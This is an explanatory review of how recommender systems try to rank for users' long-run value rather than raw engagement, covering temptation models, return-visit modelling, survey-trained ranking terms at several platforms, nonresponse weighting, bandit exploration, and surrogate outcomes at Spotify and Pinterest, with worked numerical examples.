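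The right correction also depends on what the person would do otherwise. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives each item an enrichment score, for what the user gets from it, and a temptation score, for its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted sum of the two. In the invented numbers below, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation has a weight of 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull |
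|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Quiz show | 5 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Sleep | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |

If Ruth's alternative is another app, recommending only the documentary fails, because she scrolls instead and gets 1, whereas the quiz show would have kept her and given her 5. If her alternative is sleep, the quiz show leaves her 5 worse off, and the best feed is dull enough that she goes to bed. Scrolling and sleep have the same pull, so she would make the same choices on the platform in both cases, and the platform would have to learn about her alternative some other way.

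One of the paper's authors had a milder version of this problem. They ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when they had little else to do.

The paper tries to estimate how enriching items are by combining ratings with choices. It assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, so the gap between the two carries information about temptation. In simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the method beat recommenders that ignored temptation. Neither test shows that people spent their time better. The paper limits the method mainly to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, because on a social feed seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it.

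### Inferring value from return visits

Surveys and ratings are scarce, so it would be useful to infer value from behaviour. In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look at whether people come back. They reason that a valuable session raises the chance of a return visit for a long time, while the effect of a merely compelling one soon fades.

They write the rate at which a person visits at time *t* as:

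$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

Here *μ* is a base rate and each *t′* is the time of an earlier session. The number *α*₁ measures how much that session's content appealed to impulse, and *α*₂ measures how well it matched what the person values. The two *β*s set how fast each effect fades. This is a Hawkes process, which also describes earthquakes, where one shock temporarily makes others more likely.

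The approach depends on the assumption that the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of value (*β*₁ > *β*₂). In most of the simulations *β*₁ was 4 and *β*₂ was 1, so after one unit of time about 2% of the impulse effect and 37% of the value effect remained. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the two rates differ and some technical conditions hold, enough visits will reveal both sets of preferences. One condition is that what a person sees can't depend on when they visited before, which would be hard to guarantee on a feed that responds to recent activity.

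The experiments used simulated users who behaved exactly according to the model. When the two rates were equal, the estimates of what users valued were very poor, but they improved as the gap between the rates widened. With a large enough gap, a recommender using the estimates reached the highest value possible in the simulation, while one that mixed impulse and value did much worse when they conflicted. These results confirm that the estimation works if the assumption is true, but they don't test whether it is true of real users.

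The amount of data required is also a problem. To test different fading rates, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. Somebody who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. They suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help, but requires knowing who is similar in what they value as well as in what they watch.

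Habit is the most serious problem for this method, as it is for any measure that counts return visits. The method separates a fast effect from a slow one mathematically, but it only assumes that the slow one is value. If a habit outlasts the benefit of a good session, the method will treat the habit as value and the benefit as the fast effect, and will then reinforce the habit.

Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, citing evidence that people stay longer with services they value.

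There is some evidence that habit matters. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the users used Facebook 22% less and reported higher wellbeing. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the earlier use was habitual. Some users may instead have found better things to do, but either way their earlier use overstated what Facebook was worth to them.

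This also counts against part of the Kleinberg model, in which System 2 knows the value of an average visit and opens the app only if such a visit leaves the user better off. No user is therefore worse off on average. If people also open the app out of habit, they may keep losing from it for years without the sudden exit that the model predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise this gap and name habit formation as a subject for future work.

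### How human bias passes into feeds

The models so far treat the content as fixed and interpret one person's behaviour. Morewedge and colleagues ask what an algorithm learns when it trains on such behaviour from many people. Their short commentary, which presents no new data, describes three ways bias enters the algorithm.

One explanation is fast thinking. People short of time rely on habits and on whatever option comes first, and the algorithm records the result as a preference. If people save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it cuts their present income, an algorithm trained on data from the first arrangement will register a liking for saving that one trained on the second will not.

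In another model, what people want now conflicts with what they think they should choose. Morewedge and colleagues say that Netflix users fill their lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. They cite a 2009 study of DVD rentals, and *Recommendation and Temptation* identifies the rental company as Quickflix. The study is good evidence that people put off films they think they should watch, but weaker evidence about what Netflix's recommender does.

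The last route, popularity, does not require a lapse of self-control. A recommender has more data on popular items and can predict responses to them more accurately, so it recommends new and niche items less often.

An audit of two Facebook algorithms provides the best evidence that the choice of training data matters. The algorithm trained on what people consumed in the news feed showed more bias against other social groups than the one trained on whom people added as friends, which is a more deliberate choice. This suggests that giving more weight to deliberate behaviour would be an easy improvement. Morewedge and colleagues also recommend surveys and longer periods of observation. They don't want stated preferences to replace behavioural data entirely, because people often can't explain their own choices.

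*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, a paper from April 2026, extends the argument from individuals to societies. It defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the behaviour that algorithms predict and the human goals those predictions should serve. The paper describes how behavioural data is skewed towards quick reactions, and how the feed changes what people do and then learns from the changed behaviour. It argues that this feedback loop, across millions of users, produces hostility between political groups and envy among teenagers.

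The paper's clearest evidence for the loop is MusicLab, an experiment that ranked unknown artists' songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the most popular songs differed between identical versions of the market, and a song's quality predicted its popularity poorly. MusicLab had no personalised recommendations, so ranking by popularity is enough to weaken the link between popularity and quality. The experiment provides little evidence about polarisation or mental health. On those topics, the paper offers no new data and acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the harm.

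The paper also makes the stronger claim that some values, such as diversity of views and stable preferences, can't be protected by adding terms to a ranking formula and need limits on the feedback loop itself. If this is right, much of the work on better value functions is misdirected. But the paper offers no model or test to support the claim. It also cites large field experiments in which different ranking modestly reduced polarisation with little loss of engagement, which suggests that changing the formula can do some good.

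### Are people really two systems?

Dividing Ruth into an impulsive half and a sensible half leaves out most of what motivates people. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of someone who values news about the economy but reads about sport after work because they are too tired for anything else. This person isn't hooked or failing to control themselves, and a feed that showed them economics at nine in the evening would be a poor match for what they want in a new way.

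Kleinberg and colleagues use the two systems as a simplification and say that they don't rely on the psychological theory behind the names. Their results broadly hold when interest fades gradually instead of ending at a random moment. The assumption that System 1's enjoyment counts for nothing is harder to defend. Even if Ruth laughs at the three unwanted clips, the model still counts each one as a loss of 1.

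In the example, the lessons can still beat the clips when we count Ruth's enjoyment of unwanted items. If each unwanted item gives her enjoyment worth 0.5, the clips are worth 2.5 and the lessons 4.5. The clips overtake the lessons only if an unwanted item is worth more than 1.5, which is 50% more than what she gives up to watch it. Other numbers could give a different answer, and the model can't determine how much the enjoyment should count, because Ruth at midnight and Ruth at breakfast disagree about that.

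Several conclusions hold without assuming that people have a second self. The drawn-out series on fixing a tap gets more engagement than the short video, even though Ruth has a single, consistent aim. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models visits as one process in which people come more often when the content is good enough and less often when it isn't, and their interest declines as they consume more. A person like this can consume too much of a good feed without any inner conflict. *Recommendation and Temptation* takes no position on whether temptation comes from a second self, from impatience or from the item's own appeal, since economists have models of all three. It assumes only that what draws people to an item can differ from what they get from it.

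## How survey answers, quality scores and controls enter the ranking

Ruth's app could ask her about her regret, but it can't ask about all 240 videos she watches in an evening, and a ranking formula needs a number for every video it might show her, including ones she has never seen. Companies therefore train models on a small number of survey answers to predict the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise said they already used item-level surveys.

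### From a question on the screen to a term in the formula

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen, and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without stopping the video. Because the question interrupts people, it appears on only about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. At 240 videos a night, Ruth would answer about once every six weeks.

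Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so that respondents have seen enough to form an opinion. It therefore gets no answers about videos people swipe away at once. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta instead showed their questions at random, whether the viewer had watched the video or skipped it.

Next, the company trains a model on the answers. A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large ranking model from scratch, but they are enough to train a small model that combines the large one's predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this design. The app asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and Meta reduces the answers to two classes. The small model takes in the main ranker's predictions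 and some other data about the user and the video, and outputs the probability of a good answer. It might learn, for example, that people who are likely to finish a video but unlikely to "like" it tend to give it low marks. It can apply that pattern to viewers who have never answered a survey.

The prediction then has to affect the order of the feed. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's formula, which simply adds more terms to the weighted sum:

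$$\text{score}(u,i) = \text{other terms} + \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{answer}_k \mid u,i)$$

TikTok asks users in one survey whether they liked a recent video, and in another whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. The satisfaction model predicts the answer "I don't like it", so the formula must give this prediction a negative weight to rank such videos lower.

Kuaishou uses survey answers to change how the main ranker is trained, instead of adding a term to the ranking formula. A separate branch of the network trains only on survey answers, because billions of clicks would otherwise swamp the few answers. A further training objective, adapted from a method for training chatbots on human preferences, compares a video rated "satisfied" with one rated "dissatisfied". It pushes the main ranker to score the first higher than the second by a wider margin than the survey branch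 does. The app uses only the main ranker's score to build a feed.

These systems follow older ones at YouTube and Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and co-authors on how YouTube predicts survey responses with a neural network and uses the predictions in ranking. They also quote a 2021 post by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, who said the company had trained a model on the survey responses it received to predict everyone's. Facebook wrote that year about models that predict whether people would call a post "worth your time" or "inspirational". In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The survey question wasn't about accuracy, so what people considered worth their time must have overlapped somewhat with what was true.

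### What the companies' tests found

All the results below come from the companies themselves.

| Test | Question | Change in answers and complaints | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou, 7 days, two parts of the service | Satisfied with this video? | "Satisfied" up 0.5% and 0.9%; "dissatisfied" down 1.1% and 0.7% | Up 0.04% in both |
| Yu and colleagues, TikTok | Liked it? Suitable for the platform? | Reports down 1.75%, dislikes down 2.57% | Up 0.01% after one upgrade to the model |
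| Meta, Facebook Reels, over 10 million users | Matches your interests? | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% | "Improved", with no figure |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, a Meta video feed, 14 days | Likely to return for more like this? | Reported content down 1.36%, "not interested" down 2.6% | Sessions per user up 0.030% (±0.026) |

Better survey answers are the least surprising result, since these systems train on the same questions. The fall in reports and "not interested" taps is stronger evidence because people do both unprompted. Retention rose by only 0.03%, or three extra sessions for every 10,000.

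Meta also reports a 5.2% rise in total engagement on Reels, far more than the changes in the other tests. Its post doesn't include the test's length or margins of error, so the figure is hard to compare with the rest. At Kuaishou, watch time rose by about half a percent, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of lasting value to users. A seven-day test can't establish that, because watch time would also have risen if the new ranking had merely kept users up later.

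### What a weak prediction is worth

One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explain only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

Suppose predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, and a feed shows only the tenth of videos with the highest predictions. Those predictions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The true answers rise by that amount multiplied by the correlation *ρ*:

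$$E[\text{answer} \mid \text{top tenth by prediction}] = 1.75\,\rho$$

With a perfect predictor the gain is 1.75 standard deviations, and with *ρ* = 0.2 it is 0.35. A gain of 0.35 is a small advantage for a single video. The chance that a chosen video is better than average rises from 50% to about 64%, and only about one in six of the chosen videos belongs in the true top tenth.

But Ruth watches 240 videos in an evening. If the model's mistakes on different videos are independent, they mostly cancel out, and her average answer would almost always be 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than it would be for randomly chosen videos. So a predictor that is nearly useless for a single video can noticeably improve a whole evening's feed.

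The mistakes may not be independent, though. Cunningham and colleagues report that a model can perform differently on cats and on politics, or for different users. If a correlation of 0.2 were an average of 0.3 on one topic and 0.1 on another, the gains would be 0.53 and 0.18. If the model's predictions for Ruth are off, they will stay off all evening, and watching more videos won't help. Some platforms concluded they might need to collect extra answers where the model is weak.

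The figure of 0.2 may also understate how well a model predicts people's opinions, because the answers are noisy. If half the variation in answers came from careless taps and passing moods, the correlation between the model's predictions and the underlying opinions would be about 0.28 and the gain about 0.5. Flattering answers aren't this kind of noise, because they shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

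A real feed would rank by predicted engagement as well as predicted survey answers. Suppose the two are unrelated and on the same scale, and the feed again shows the top tenth, ranked by their weighted sum.

| Weight on predicted answer (engagement = 1) | Predicted engagement of chosen videos | True survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.68 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Survey only | 0 | 0.35 |

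A survey weight of 0.3 gives up 4% of the engagement gain and captures 29% of the benefit the survey could deliver. Ranking by the survey alone loses the entire engagement gain, so a company would find a small survey term easier to adopt than a large one. Meta's design uses engagement predictions as part of the survey prediction, so the two probably overlap. Ranking by engagement would then already deliver part of the benefit, and the survey term would add less.

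### People who don't answer

The few users who answer a survey question may differ from those who don't. Suppose an app shows its question 500 times to keen users and 500 times to reluctant users. Keen users answer 10% of the time, and 80% of their answers are "satisfied". Reluctant users answer 2% of the time, and 40% of their answers are "satisfied". The app receives 50 answers from keen users and 10 from reluctant users, and 44 of the 60 are "satisfied", or 73%. The correct figure for all 1,000 viewings is 60%.

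TikTok corrects for this with a second model that predicts how likely each user is to answer. It then weights each answer by one divided by that probability. In the example, each keen user's answer counts for 10 people and each reluctant user's for 50, which brings the estimate back to 60%.

Yu and colleagues measured the benefit by the chance that the model ranks a video with the answer it is looking for above one without it, where a coin toss would score 0.5. The correction raised this from 0.742 to 0.766 for the satisfaction survey and from 0.785 to 0.796 for the question about suitability. Among the quarter of people least likely to respond, the satisfaction score rose from 0.71 to 0.855, although that group supplies few answers to check against. (Scores like these look much better than a correlation of 0.2, but they are on a different scale. If one answer in ten is "I don't like it",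 a score of 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26.)

Weighting can make an estimate more sensitive to one person's answer. In the example, one reluctant user who changes their mind moves the corrected estimate by five percentage points, but would have moved the raw figure by less than two. Bakhshi and colleagues, who also weighted their survey answers, limited the most extreme weights for this sort of reason.

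The correction also assumes that people who don't answer the survey would have answered like similar people who did, which the company can't easily check. If Ruth taps an answer only when a video annoys her, her answers misrepresent her evening, and giving them more weight makes the estimate worse. Yu and colleagues add that some people tap answers at random, a problem they have not solved.

### The question and its weight

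Workshop participants had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Several also said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers don't separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

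Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions on a Meta video feed, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. The questions asked whether the video was worth the person's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Using past behaviour alone, the researchers correctly predicted whether someone would come back the next day 78% of the time. Adding the "return" answer raised this to 83%, while adding "worth your time" left it at 78% and adding "interests" made no reliable difference.

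This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that time well spent and retention go together. It may only mean that "worth your time" is too easy a question. Or, as with Ruth, whether people return the next day may have little to do with whether the last visit was worthwhile. The "return" question has the opposite weakness, because Ruth could truthfully answer "very likely" about the videos she regrets, and a feed trained on her answer would learn her habit.

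The "return" answer may also depend more on the person than on the video, since someone who opens the app every day will probably say they are likely to return whatever they have just seen. The researchers controlled for 28 days of past activity, which should remove some of this dependence but perhaps not all. The dependence would help explain why an answer that improved the forecast by five percentage points raised sessions by only 0.03% once it entered the ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish longer-term effects on users.

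They also avoided giving the survey a say on every video. Their small model predicts the probability *p̂* that someone would give one of the two favourable answers, and the system then changes the score by fixed rules:

- If *p̂* is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. At this threshold, 80% of the model's favourable predictions are correct.
- If *p̂* is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below it falls. Here the model is right 60% of the time.
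- Anything in between keeps its original score.

Suppose the boost is 0.05, the penalty rate is 0.5, and three videos each start with a score of 0.50. If their predictions are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, their final scores are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.41. The thresholds prevent uncertain predictions from changing the score, which is sensible for a weak predictor. Someone still has to choose the size of the boost and the penalty.

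The test results show how hard that choice is. Sessions rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. To find out whether a different boost was better by 0.01%, the company would need about seven times as many users, and that many again for each further setting.

A company that chooses a survey question and its weight by their effect on retention is still optimising for retention, and is using the survey to do it better. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others did not. Companies may also choose questions for other reasons. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial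 demotion.

### Inferring value from a rare complaint

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to infer whether a person values a post without using a survey. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and clicks, replies and retweets as noisy signs of it. To learn how strongly each sign indicates value, they need one action whose meaning they already know, which they call an anchor. At Twitter they used the "See less often" button, assuming that someone who presses it on a post does not value that post.

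As a simplified example, suppose people press the button on 1% of all posts, and only on posts they don't value. If the designer assumes that people value half of what they see, then they press it on 2% of the posts they don't value. If they press it on 0.2% of the posts they retweet, a tenth of those posts must be ones they don't value, since a tenth of 2% is 0.2%.

| Posts the user | Share with "See less often" | Implied share valued |
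|---|---|---|
| Saw | 1% | 50% |
| Clicked | 0.8% | 60% |
| Replied to | 0.5% | 75% |
| Retweeted | 0.2% | 90% |

On Twitter's real data, covering millions of users, the method again ranked a retweet as better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as better evidence than a click. By contrast, the ranking weights Twitter published in 2023 counted a reply many times as much as a retweet. Those weights may not be a mistake if replies bring people back, but they are hard to defend as a measure of what readers value. The method can also learn what combinations of actions mean, which a weighted sum cannot.

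Milli and colleagues state three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the post.
2. Pressing it doesn't cause any of the other actions. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
3. A press means the same thing whatever came before it. Someone who clicked on a post and then pressed "See less often" dislikes it just as surely as someone who pressed it straight away.

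The table also relies on the stronger assumption that people who dislike a post are equally likely to press the button whether or not they clicked on it. The full method drops this assumption, but it then needs the click rates for posts people value and for posts they don't. Milli and colleagues estimate these rates from two sets of past recommendations, one random and one chosen by the algorithm. Suppose people clicked on 10% of the random posts and 16% of the chosen ones. If the designer assumes that people valued 30% of the random posts and 60% of the chosen ones, two equations give a click rate of 24% on valued posts and 4% on the others. If the designer instead assumes that people valued 50% of the chosen posts, the estimated rates become 31% and 1%.

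The designer's guesses affect the result. Milli and colleagues call this step a rough heuristic, and warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks will get more clicks for reasons other than value. The initial assumption that people value half of all posts matters much less, because changing it rescales the results without changing their order.

Ruth's silence is a bigger difficulty. She never presses "See less often" on the videos that keep her up, because she enjoys them at the time. With so few complaints, the method would estimate their value to her as high. "Value" here can only mean what the anchor detects, which is irritation at a single post. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the designer gives value its meaning by choosing the anchor. A designer who cared about regret could try using an answer given the next morning as the anchor, but that would bring back the survey and its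 shortage of answers.

Milli and colleagues assess their method qualitatively, by asking how well the model captures what they meant by value. They don't judge it by engagement because they doubt that engagement measures value. This is consistent, but it leaves open whether people would be happier with such a feed.

### Scores that are the same for everyone

A quality signal avoids much of the shortage of data, because one judgement of a post applies to everyone who might see it. Stray and colleagues describe how companies first identified clickbait with simple measures, such as the ratio of clicks to shares, and later with more effective classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled. Other scores need no labels. For example, Facebook has used how much traffic a website gets from outside the platform and the site's position in the network of links on the web.

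A mistake in a shared score also affects everyone. Toxic-language classifiers, for example, can misinterpret what people mean in ways biased by race and gender. Some platforms therefore look for agreement among different kinds of user. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Bridging-based ranking builds on this idea by favouring items approved by people who usually disagree.

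Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement conflict, especially for posts on politics and health. This is hard to measure because a feed can make the two appear to conflict even when they are unrelated. If the feed shows only posts whose combined score passes a threshold, a low-quality post gets in only if its predicted engagement is high, and a post with low predicted engagement gets in only if its quality is high. Participants still thought they had enough evidence of a real conflict, and some platforms now rank political and health posts differently from other posts. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

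### How often people use controls, and what they add

Most platforms said that only a few percent of their users use any control over ranking other than following accounts. When Meta let users hide "like" counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more visible or prompting people to use them.

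Rare actions, like rare survey answers, can still be useful for ranking because a model trained on them can predict how other people would respond. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used the predicted dislike in ranking. Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and ratings of whether they led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%.

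People also abuse that influence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Groups sometimes coordinate such campaigns. Platforms respond by capping the effect of these signals or by scoring how trustworthy each user's reports are. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because nobody can choose to receive one. But a survey model that uses predicted likes and watch time as inputs, as the one for Reels does, could be skewed by any manipulation of those inputs until new survey answers correct it.

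A company can learn from a user pressing a button even if that user's own feed stays the same. Stray and colleagues cite research in which fake controls made people more satisfied without improving anything, and other research in which people didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked. To find out whether a control works, a company therefore has to compare the feeds of people who used it with the feeds of people who didn't, rather than ask users whether they feel in control.

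## Exploration and exploitation when the goal is long-run value

A model that predicts survey answers can learn only from videos the feed has shown. If Ruth's app has never shown her a woodworking video, the company can't tell from her history whether she would be glad to have watched one. It can show her what it already believes is best (exploitation) or show her something else to find out what she thinks of it (exploration). Exploration takes more time and more recommendations when the feedback is slower and rarer than clicks.

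### The bandit problem

The standard model of the choice between exploration and exploitation is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. In a feed, each video is a machine, and the reward might be a click or a "yes" to "Was this worth your time?"

Bandit algorithms try to keep regret low. Regret here is a technical term for the reward lost by not picking the best option every time, and has nothing to do with how Ruth feels at breakfast:

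$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, r(a^*) - r(a_t) \,\right]$$

Here *a*ₜ is the option chosen at step *t*, *a*\* is the best option, and *r* is an option's average reward.

Suppose an app can show a video about pasta or one about bread. So far, 60 of 100 answers about the pasta video and 2 of 4 about the bread video have been "yes". If the app always picks the higher average, it will show pasta from now on. But 4 answers are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate for bread might be 70%. Each showing of pasta would then lose 0.1 of a "yes" on average, for a regret of 100 after 1,000 showings, and the mistake would go uncorrected because the app would get no more answers about bread.

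Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, avoids this trap:

1. For each video, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its true rate. With *y* "yes" answers, *n* "no" answers and no prior opinion, this is a Beta(1 + *y*, 1 + *n*) distribution, which is wide when there are few answers and narrow when there are many.
2. It draws one random number from each distribution.
3. It shows the video with the highest draw.
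4. It adds any answer to that video's count and starts again.

In the example, bread has the higher draw about 32% of the time. If half of its answers are still "yes" after 100 answers, this share falls to about 8%, and the app mostly stops exploring it. If the answers are good instead, the app comes to favour bread.

### What a scarce answer costs

Suppose people would endorse one kind of video 60% of the time and another kind 55% of the time. A company usually wants no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of answers it needs for each option is:

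$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.60 and 0.55, *n* is about 1,530. If the gap were half as large, the company would need about four times as many answers.

The number of showings needed depends on how often people answer. The last column is the number of endorsements lost by showing the worse option that many times.

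| How often the company gets an answer | Showings per option | Endorsements lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every showing, as with a click | 1,530 | 77 |
| 1 in 100 | 153,000 | 7,650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15.3 million | 765,000 |

The last row roughly matches Kuaishou, which gets less than one survey answer per 10,000 views. If each kind of video had 10,000 views a day, the comparison would take about four hours with clicks, 15 days at a 1% response rate, and more than four years at Kuaishou's rate.

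A bandit algorithm can reduce the loss because it moves views to the better option as answers arrive, instead of waiting for a fixed test to end. Companies can also share what they learn between similar videos. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google does this on a short-video service with billions of users. The ranking network already summarises each pairing of a user and a video as 128 numbers. Google's method uses these to estimate the expected reward and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random reward for each video from the estimated distribution and ranks videos by the draws, as in Thompson sampling. The estimates were more uncertain for new and unpopular videos, as they should be. But the reward here was whether people finished the video, which the company observes on every view.

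Delay is a separate problem, and more users don't solve it. If the outcome takes 60 days to observe and the app makes 10,000 recommendations a day, it will make 600,000 before the first result arrives. By then, many of the videos will be out of date.

### Quick signals for slow outcomes

The usual way to handle a slow outcome is to use a surrogate measure, a quicker signal that stands in for it. Doctors use cholesterol this way when they don't want to wait years to see who develops heart disease.

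A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still be a bad target. Suppose 50% of people who finish a video come back the next week, compared with 30% of those who don't. The app then shortens its videos, and the share of people who finish rises from 40% to 60%. If the old return rates still held for each group, the share of people who come back would rise from 38% to 42%. But if the shorter videos are no better, the extra finishers are no more likely to come back than they were before, and the share stays at 38%.

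Spotify faced a milder version of this problem with podcasts. It wanted to maximise the number of days, out of the first 60, on which a new listener played a show. The first paper on the problem, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), found that shows differed greatly in how well they kept listeners, even within a category, so Spotify couldn't simply use the average for comedy to predict how a new comedy podcast would do.

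The later and fuller account is *Impatient Bandits*, by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025). A model trained on older shows learns how the first days of listening relate to the rest. It then updates its estimate for each new show, and the uncertainty of that estimate, as each day's listening data arrives. In simulations built from real listening records, the estimates were fairly accurate after 10 days, and the method did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data at once. An algorithm that used only whether people came back the next day did poorly and kept making mistakes at a steady rate.

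Without training on older shows, the method did about as badly as waiting the full 60 days. So a company that wants to predict next month's endorsement from today's behaviour still has to wait at first, while it collects a large number of answers given a month later.

Spotify then tested the method in a two-month live experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The app scored each podcast by multiplying the chance that a person would try it by the number of days they were expected to listen if they did. A show with a 20% chance of being tried and 3 expected days of listening scores 0.6, while one with a 10% chance and 10 expected days scores 1. The old system gave every new show the same default number of days until its 60-day results came in. The new method increased listening days from recommendations of recent shows by over 50%, and from recommendations overall by 7%, with slightly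 fewer first listens.

This is good evidence for learning from partial results, but it provides little evidence about exploration because the live system always showed the podcasts with the highest estimates. Zhang and colleagues explain that deliberate exploration "was not a priority for our test partners". In addition, the long-term measure counts listening whether or not people do it out of habit.

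It would be hard to use the same method for wellbeing. Each 60-day result at Spotify is for one listener and one podcast. Ruth would watch 14,400 videos in 60 evenings, and the company couldn't tell from a life-satisfaction survey at the end which of them had helped.

### How Pinterest chose its signals

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, published two relevant papers in July 2026. One of them, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company looks for surrogates for retention. The team studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. The team then examined which behaviour on the day between the two periods predicted this change.

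The answer depended on how behaviour was measured. One version compared the amount of each behaviour with the person's own history, and the other compared the amount per item shown.

| Behaviour | Link with later use, by amount | Link with later use, per item shown |
|---|---|---|
| Saving Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Moving from one Pin to related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Engaging deeply with varied content | Positive | Positive |
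| Clicking on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Engaging lightly with varied content | Positive | Negative |

Clicks looked like a good sign partly because they measured how much someone browsed, and people who see more Pins do more of almost everything. A company that checked only the first column would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Careful screening didn't prevent a failure at Pinterest. The company began to lower the rank of Pins it expected people to open and abandon within a second. The main results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed falling retention and engagement among "non-core" users, who use the app differently. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. Pinterest then cut the threshold for this group to half a second. In a month-long test, sessions with a meaningful action rose 0.16%, total time spent rose 0.35%, and people hid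 and reported fewer Pins.

Wang and colleagues call a chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole" and treat a deeper one as a success. They argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which make users return sooner, which in turn improves retention. They acknowledge that the evidence is observational. Free time could also explain the pattern, since somebody with a free week will both browse for longer and come back sooner. Even if they are right, Ruth's two hours of videos would be close to an ideal session on this measure.

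### Does exploration pay off?

An ordinary experiment tends to undervalue exploration. Unfamiliar items often reduce engagement in the short run, so the group that sees them looks worse. Both groups also choose from the same stock of videos, so the comparison group can also see any hit that exploration uncovers.

Su and colleagues dealt with the second problem by dividing the videos as well as the users. In one version, 5% of users saw only 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users saw only a different 5% of the videos. One group's feed had places reserved for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost its reserved place and competed with everything else.

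With exploration, 58.5% more videos collected over 1,000 positive interactions within a week. Over three months, about 50% more passed higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million. So exploration was finding some very popular videos as well as giving obscure ones a brief audience.

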